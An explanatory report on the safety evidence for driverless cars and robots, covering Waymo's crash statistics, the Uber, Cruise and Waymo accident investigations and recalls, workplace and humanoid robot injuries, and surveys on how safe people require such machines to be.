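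Crash records are even harder to compare when a human supervises the car. The supervisor may prevent crashes that the software would have had, so the record measures the software and the supervisor together. Supervisors can also cause crashes. In Atlanta in January 2026, a May Mobility safety driver fell asleep with a hand resting on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

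Most of the evidence on driverless cars so far is about Waymo. Its vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that nobody can yet say whether the industry as a whole is safer than human drivers.

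### What the crash rates leave out

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing typical drivers would reduce injuries, but a lower standard than the attentive driver that Waymo modelled in simulation. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for real attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Such drivers would have to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo.

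Waymo's comparison also includes only cities that get little snow, so the results don't show how the company's cars would perform in a northern winter.

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, and a dangerous update could take months to show up in them. Separating the versions leaves too few crashes to compare. The data are thin even for whole cities. Jang's insurance paper used 116 million Waymo miles in four cities to calculate how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own record when estimating its crash rate. That weight was between 12% and 46%, with the rest going to the other cities' records.

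Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data leave out human-driven cars in the same position. One such crash happened in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't ready for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA.

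The comparison leaves out freeways, although Waymo sold freeway rides in five areas until November 2026. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways, partly because three of them had driven into a construction zone. Waymo said its recent encounters with construction zones on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called such incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Even if the comparison included freeways, incidents without a collision would not count toward Waymo's crash rate.

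## Accident investigations of driverless cars

Investigators reconstruct individual accidents from sensor logs, video and interviews to find out why they happened, which crash rates don't show. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for an accident's probable cause and recommends changes, without assigning blame. NHTSA looks for defects, which companies correct through recalls. Robotaxi recalls are usually software updates, and the cars often stay on the road.

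### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver was at the wheel. The SUV's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The table, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified her.

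| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crosses the SUV's |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
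| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving across the road. It treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

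By 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV could no longer steer around Herzberg. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. It gave the safety driver no warning during that second. It was then programmed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible. The software instead sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

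Tempe police estimated that Uber's SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 14 mph. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

That left the safety driver, who spent 34% of the drive looking down towards her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again 1 second before it. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

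Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its label changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is weak evidence about other crashes, since the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to investigate. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman combined their findings into one timeline.

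The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. While she was in the robotaxi's lane, it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She left the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the next lane, in front of a Nissan. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for possible collisions between other road users.

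The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the robotaxi, whose software lost track of her within a second. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that the robotaxi would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment, but the command to brake came half a second later. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

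The car started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had recorded a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after a crash to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until a spinning wheel triggered a fault mode that stopped it. Without that fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time.

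Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have led the designers to favour clearing the lane quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly for human advice after any collision, even if it blocks traffic.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although more than 100 of its people knew about it by the time the company met regulators and journalists. The video it showed to the press ended at the moment of impact. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise reported the dragging to NHTSA and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief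 executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

Most of this account relies on an investigation that Cruise paid for. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that the law firm also represented General Motors, Cruise's owner, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The technical findings are heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, which makes the failures they include more believable.

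### Waymo and school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its far side, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation, described in its *ODI Resume* (2025).

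Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a conflict between two rules. The cars are designed to stop for school buses, but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the update a car that had stopped for a bus could wrongly infer that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way. The rule about keeping out of the way had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, so miles driven before the update gave little indication of the danger.

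Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall in December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had recorded 19 violations, one while a student was still in the road, and had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when buses were picking up and dropping off children. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and that the district had counted a 20th citation by 1 December.

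On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't explain the agent's mistake. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

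In this case, the car would have been safer if it had not asked remote staff for advice. Such advice helps only if staff are right more often than the software in the cases it refers to them. The type of mistake also matters, because waiting too long behind a bus delays traffic by a minute or so, but a car that drives on too early may hit a child. An operator could therefore have a second person confirm any advice to drive on.

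Another Waymo passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, a period in which schools were closed for part of the time.

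A violation after a fix may have a different cause from the fault that was fixed. In the January case, the software correctly stopped the car and a person then told it to proceed, so no change to the courtesy rule could have prevented the violation. But a child in the road is in the same danger whatever the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company suspend service while its cars are known to be breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars.

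### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried into the road between two vehicles in a queue. An empty Waymo coming the other way hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had been driving at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

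Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo called the car's "significant reduction in impact speed and severity" a safety benefit of its technology. Waymo also defended the car by comparing it with the company's model of an attentive driver. This comparison tests how quickly the car reacted, which matters because a few tenths of a second make a large difference at such a short distance. It does not test whether 17 mph was sensible, because the model starts at the speed the robotaxi was already travelling. NHTSA is investigating whether that speed was sensible, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

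The choice of speed matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If two cars brake equally hard from the same spot, one from 15 mph and the other from 17 mph, the faster car is still doing 8 mph where the slower one stops, since 17² − 15² = 8². Its speed there would actually be slightly higher, because it also travels further before its brakes take hold.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but drove in, and the flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Perception had worked, but the software responded wrongly to what the sensors detected.

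The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo did not yet have a software remedy when it filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Instead, it narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This restriction depends on accurate forecasts. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

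### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began selling freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Most freeway miles are uneventful, but a car at 65 mph has nearly five times the kinetic energy of one at 30 mph. Remote staff also have less time to help, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

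In the first known series of failures, in Phoenix in April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

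Waymo stopped its freeway trips the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise construction zones or gave higher priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return in late July.

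Despite the fix, Waymo's cars were in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which cites the company's recall filing. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

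On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes but was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

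### Faults that recur

In several of these cases, the danger came from a feature engineers had added for safety or courtesy. Cruise's car pulled over to get out of traffic, Waymo's cars moved to make way for a bus, and Uber's software delayed braking to avoid reacting to a false alarm. Each feature makes sense in the situation its designers had in mind. A driver who understands why cars pull over after a crash also knows not to do it with someone under the car, but software that has only the rule needs an exception for that case. Engineers can add an exception after each accident, though they can't be sure they have foreseen every case that needs one.

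In several crashes, the software also lost information about people its sensors had already detected. Uber's discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and Cruise's lost track of a woman a few feet away. A less serious case led to Waymo's second recall of 19 November. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped on 8 May when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing cars then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars in early November. A car can keep a record of people it can no longer detect, but if it keeps the record too long, it will stop for people who have left.

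After the Santa Monica crash, the Waymo stayed in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. In the Cruise case, a bystander called for help, and there is no sign that the company did. Waymo handled the aftermath much better, but its task was easier because the girl had got up and walked to the kerb. The crash therefore did not test whether a Waymo can detect a person trapped underneath it.

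The freeway cases also show how one flaw can affect many cars at once, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones usually makes that mistake alone. Twelve of the 13 incursions in April and May happened on two days, when several cars with the same software met the same closures.

### Few injuries and an "imminent hazard"

California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard, although the company's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both can be true because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeway driving and incursions that end without a collision.

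The lack of injuries is also limited evidence of safety. Waymo reported 24 incursions in the spring and autumn of 2026, none of which hurt anyone. By the zero-failure rule, this rules out only an injury rate above about 12% per incursion. Workers in these zones are on foot beside traffic and expect the cones to keep it out.

Suppose one incursion in 50 kills a worker (an invented figure). At 24 incursions a year, that would be about one death every two years. At the 2013 rate, human drivers covering Waymo's four million miles a week would cause about 2.3 deaths a year. The fleet could therefore be safer than human drivers overall and still expose one small group to a serious danger that the company could remove by keeping its cars off freeways.

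The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions", and that the November incidents came after Waymo had corrected the software for similar ones in May. Incursions after the update are evidence that the company's own tests cannot yet show whether the software flaw is gone.

Banning robotaxis from freeways may also cause injuries. Passengers who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway may drive themselves or ride with a human driver, and robotaxis that avoid freeways spend longer on streets with pedestrians and junctions. Nobody has published figures that show whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes.

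### What cases cannot show about frequency

The number of known cases depends on how closely the cars are observed. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation because of a television station's video, and thought similar incidents had probably already happened unnoticed. Austin's buses have cameras that record every vehicle that passes a stop arm. A district without such cameras would report fewer violations even if the cars drove the same way.

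Individual cases also don't show how often the cars handled the same situation safely. Education Week reports that Waymo told a local news station its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Waymo linked 12 citations, over about seven weeks, to the original fault. If "thousands" means 2,000, that is roughly one citation per 1,200 encounters. The true rate of violations would be higher if police missed some. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require the same figure for humans. Waymo's safety board looked at such figures before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

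A growing fleet produces more cases even if each car becomes safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while crashes per million miles fell. A company with few known cases may have few cars or, like Tesla, may withhold the details of its crashes.

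## Injury records of robots in workplaces, public places and homes

Industrial robots had killed factory workers decades before the first robotaxi carried a passenger, so their injury records go back much further. These records are also harder to interpret, because nobody publishes how many hours robots run near people, whereas Waymo publishes how far its cars drive.

### Deaths and injuries at work

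The first death caused by a robot in the United States was in 1979, when a robot arm at a car plant struck a worker and kept working for half an hour before anyone noticed. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots. Of these, 32 were in manufacturing. The robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power in 32 of the 41 cases.

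At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The records describe the job in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Federal investigators examined another case, in which a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again. A fence keeps people away from a robot while it works, but someone has to go inside when it jams. That person is supposed to cut the power and lock the switch before going in.

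Two newer studies cover nonfatal injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) uses the severe injury reports that employers send to the federal safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines claims filed with the state insurer, most of them for minor injuries.

| Record | Cases | Fixed robot | Mobile robot | Unclear |
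|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, United States, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Severe accidents, United States, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 | 0 |
| Compensation claims, Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 | 75 |

In the severe accidents, fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or fractured heads and torsos, and mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. Mobile robots account for a larger share of these accidents than of the deaths, but this may only mean that employers had more of them by 2015. Without knowing how many of each type were in use, we can't tell which type is more dangerous.

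About 85% of the Ohio claimants missed a week of work or less. Six claimants who could never work again account for almost half of the $8.3 million in costs. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a back strained while loading parts, and in 202 cases the robot had no power at the time.

Claims fell by about half over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think that safety standards may have helped. Robots became more common worldwide over that time, so claims per robot may have fallen even faster. But the study has no count of Ohio's robots, and the state lets financially strong employers insure themselves, so some factories are missing from the data.

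Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Injury codes have no separate category for robots, so Layne had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, an earlier count by the same institute found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period.

Most of Layne's cases seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements. These cases show how dangerous a strong machine can be even when its movements are predictable, but they provide almost no evidence about robots controlled by learned policies.

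### Warehouses and the pace of work

Robots can also injure people without touching them, by changing their jobs. In Amazon's automated warehouses, robots bring shelves to the workers, who walk and lift less but repeat the same movements more often.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries were those that kept someone off work, such as broken bones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). The non-severe injuries were mostly sprains and strains, which often led to lighter duties.

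The effect on total injuries depends on how common each kind was before robots. If a traditional warehouse had two severe and three non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers (invented figures), then with robots it would have 1.2 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries. The total would rise from 5 to 6.5, even though fewer people would miss work.

Other comparisons of Amazon's warehouses conflict. A union coalition calculated that sites with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than Amazon's other sites, according to OnLabor. The news organisation Reveal found a gap of 50% for 2016 to 2019, as Engadget reported. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both injuries that led to time off work and all recordable injuries. The lower rate of injuries that led to time off work agrees with the findings of Burtch and colleagues. The lower rate of all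 recordable injuries would agree with their percentages only if severe injuries were almost twice as common as non-severe ones at the traditional sites. The comparisons cover different years and may use different definitions of "serious".

The effect of the robots is also hard to separate from the effect of the speed at which people have to work beside them. Some workers at robotic sites said they had to pick two to three times as many items as colleagues elsewhere, and Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to this faster pace. Amazon's own researchers found that back injuries among people picking items from robotic shelves became more likely as the number of picks rose. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, they proposed a limit of 1,940 repetitive movements in a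 ten-hour shift, which is about one every 19 seconds.

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, reports that workers regularly exceeded this limit and that Amazon declined to impose it. It also reports that Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies. This figure includes sites without robots, so robots can't be the whole explanation. To isolate their effect, researchers would need to compare robotic warehouses that set different quotas for similar work.

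### Robots in front of an audience

At a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a robot arm broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The boy had reached for the board before the arm finished its turn, and it held his finger down until adults freed him. Chess officials said he should have waited. Such an arm usually follows a fixed routine of moving to a square and closing its gripper, which works only if nothing but a chess piece is there. A limit on the gripper's force would have protected the boy even though he didn't wait.

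Humanoids have since injured several spectators in China. The best-documented case happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, where a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. A staff member operating the robot by remote control misjudged the safe distance, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). Yangcheng Evening News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) adds that the robot was rehearsing for a show that had not yet opened. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) calls the robot's behaviour "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which doesn't fit the museum's account.

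In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator, bruising them (China News Weekly's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应*, 2026). In March, a Unitree robot in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face while spinning with its arms swinging, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026). On 1 June, a robot doing martial arts in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt, and nobody has established why it happened, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*.

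In September, a customer in a Russian electronics shop pushed a humanoid robot, which then walked towards him and made kicking movements. The robot could have been following a program, reacting to the push or controlled by a remote operator, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026).

Of these humanoids, only the one in the museum had a known human operator. The one in Chengdu followed a preset path, which suggests a fixed program, and the reports on the other cases don't make clear how the robots were controlled. None of the reports shows that a learned model initiated a strike. A single kick can also involve more than one kind of control. For example, an operator may press a button that starts a recorded movement while a learned controller keeps the robot balanced.

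The crowd was too close, regardless of what controlled the robots. China News Weekly reports that the shows in Xiangyang, Xinjiang and Chengdu had no physical barrier. A manager at an amusement park told the magazine that anybody who can afford a robot can start a show, and that there is no common standard for what precautions operators should take. The article cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow tenfold in 2026, so injuries could become more common even if each show is as safe as before.

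### How an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

A two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power, so an emergency stop can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Mint. Michele Silva, of a functional safety engineering firm, told the newspaper that such a robot "can fall over and crush you".

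Suppose a 90 kg robot is 1.7 metres tall, with its mass spread evenly from feet to head, and topples like a stiff pole. Its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres, which releases

90 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 750 joules.

The same robot walking at 1 metre a second has only 45 joules of kinetic energy. If it fell over, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres a second (16 mph). Somebody underneath would absorb only part of the fall's energy, but the blow could land on the head of a toddler or someone lying down.

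Designers can reduce the energy released in a fall by making the robot lighter or having it lower itself first. A robot of the same height weighing 30 kg, about as much as 1X's NEO, would release 250 joules. If the 90 kg robot squats until its centre of mass is 0.4 metres above the floor before falling, it would release about 350 joules.

Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit works in warehouses and factories, uses the second approach. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that when the new Digit 5's sensors detect people, it steers around them, stops or sits down. On an earlier Digit, the emergency stop left the motors powered until the robot could halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This method is worse for someone whose hand is caught in the robot's arm,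 who wants the power off immediately. It also doesn't help if the battery or a leg motor has failed.

Neura Robotics has designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to regain its balance and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. This doesn't reduce the energy of the fall much, but it keeps the robot from falling onto people nearby. Dexmate avoids the problem of falling by putting its robot on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base, but it can't climb stairs.

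All these descriptions come from the manufacturers, and none includes figures on how often the robots still fall or how hard they hit. An international panel is working on a standard for robots that can lose their balance and expects to publish it by mid-2028. For now, it is often safest to keep the robots apart from people. The *Journal* reports that Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

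### Homes

A robot that tidies a living room can't work inside a cage, and the people who live there haven't been trained to work around it. Many of the workers in Layne's study died while clearing a jam or fixing a fault. A similar task at home would be pulling a sock out of the robot's gripper. A factory can require its staff to lock the power off before such tasks, but a ten-year-old at home won't know to do that.

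Homes are also harder for the robot to move around in. Toys and cables are in different places each day, and any of them could trip a two-legged machine. A cat or a crawling baby may be too close to its feet for its head cameras to see. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, called humanoid safety a "much, much, much harder challenge that AI on its own doesn't immediately solve", in The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Stacker, his colleague Jonathan Hurst thinks household humanoids are more than ten years away, yet 1X already sells one. Agility's customers are warehouses and factories, so it has less reason than 1X to be optimistic about homes.

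1X employees will steer NEO through harder chores. They may recognise dangers that the software would miss, but they see the room only through the robot's cameras and after a delay. If the video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 150 to return, a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels 30 centimetres in that time. Even an operator on site can misjudge distance, as happened at the museum in Xiangyang.

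Remote operation also makes the safety record harder to interpret. If employees handle the difficult chores remotely, an injury-free record is little evidence that the robot could do them safely by itself. After an injury, investigators need a log of who or what was in control at that moment.

### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

Humanoid makers told the *Journal* they knew of no one their robots had seriously hurt or killed. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as serious, since the girl in Xiangyang lost four teeth and may need surgery on her scar. A company could also fail to hear of an injury like hers, which the press reported widely only in August 2026, nine months after it happened. No public register covers humanoid injuries the way NHTSA's reports cover driverless-car crashes.

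The operating hours needed to calculate an injury rate are missing too. Shipment figures, such as the 82,000 forecast for 2026, can't replace them, because a robot that has shipped may be switched off most of the time. As an invented example, suppose 50,000 humanoids are in use and cause five serious injuries in a year. That is about one injury per million operating hours if each robot runs for two hours a week, but about one per 21 million if each runs for 40.

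Even a reliable total of operating hours would combine time spent near people with time spent away from them. A robot that spends 2,000 hours in a Plexiglas cage has hardly been tested near people, while one that performs for schoolchildren may have a dozen of them within reach for an hour. Makers would need to count the hours with someone within reach, separately for autonomous and remote operation.

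## Surveys and experiments on how safe people require these machines to be

Even if makers published exact injury rates, people would still have to decide which are acceptable. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) notes that some people think driverless cars should be nearly perfect before anyone can buy one. A rule that no driver may ever make a serious mistake would also ban human driving. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016.

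### Four standards

"Safe enough" can mean at least four things, as an invented example shows. Human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 60 in vehicles and 40 on foot, but would kill only 50 if everyone drove carefully. A driverless fleet then replaces them all and kills 65 people a year, 20 in vehicles and 45 on foot.

| Standard | What the fleet must achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No serious errors | No deaths | Fails |
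| Better than the average driver | Fewer than 100 deaths | Passes |
| Better than a careful and competent driver | Fewer than 50 deaths | Fails |
| Less total harm, and no group worse off | Fewer than 100 deaths, with no increase in vehicles or on foot | Fails, because five more pedestrians die |

No amount of testing can prove that a fleet will never make a serious error. The average driver is the easiest standard to measure, but the average includes drunk drivers. British law refers to careful and competent drivers, whose crash rate nobody knows. A standard that protects every group depends on how regulators define the groups. Counting road workers separately could reveal a danger that doesn't show in the total for pedestrians, but if there are enough small groups, at least one will do worse by chance.

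### How much risk people say they accept

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Each person rated risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, for either human-driven or self-driving cars. The share of people who accepted a risk fell as deaths became more frequent. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of people to accept both.

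Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found about the same ratio among 549 people in South Korea. The table shows the risk that half the participants in each country would accept.

| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
| Acceptable from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

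Half the participants therefore accepted some deaths, though far fewer than happen now. They also set a limit for human-driven cars that was one-eighth of the actual death rate in South Korea and about one-ninetieth of the rate in China. People in both countries travel by car anyway, so these answers are a poor guide to the risks they take in practice.

The ratio between the two kinds of car is more informative, because any tendency to answer strictly would affect both groups. It was lower for injuries, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% below its human benchmark, which would make its cars 5.6 times as safe on that measure, but its death rate is still too uncertain to compare. The participants came from places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so they may not represent either country.

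### Why people ask more of machines

Many people think they drive better than they do. In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 Americans said how safe a self-driving car or a human Uber or Lyft driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The median participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded safer cars.

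That demand makes sense for someone who really is a good driver. A person with half the average crash rate who switches to a car 10% safer than average raises their own risk by 80%. Most drivers can be safer than average if a reckless minority causes most of the crashes. In the second study, Shariff and colleagues therefore asked 896 people what share of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, whereas accurate answers from a representative sample would have a median of about 50%.

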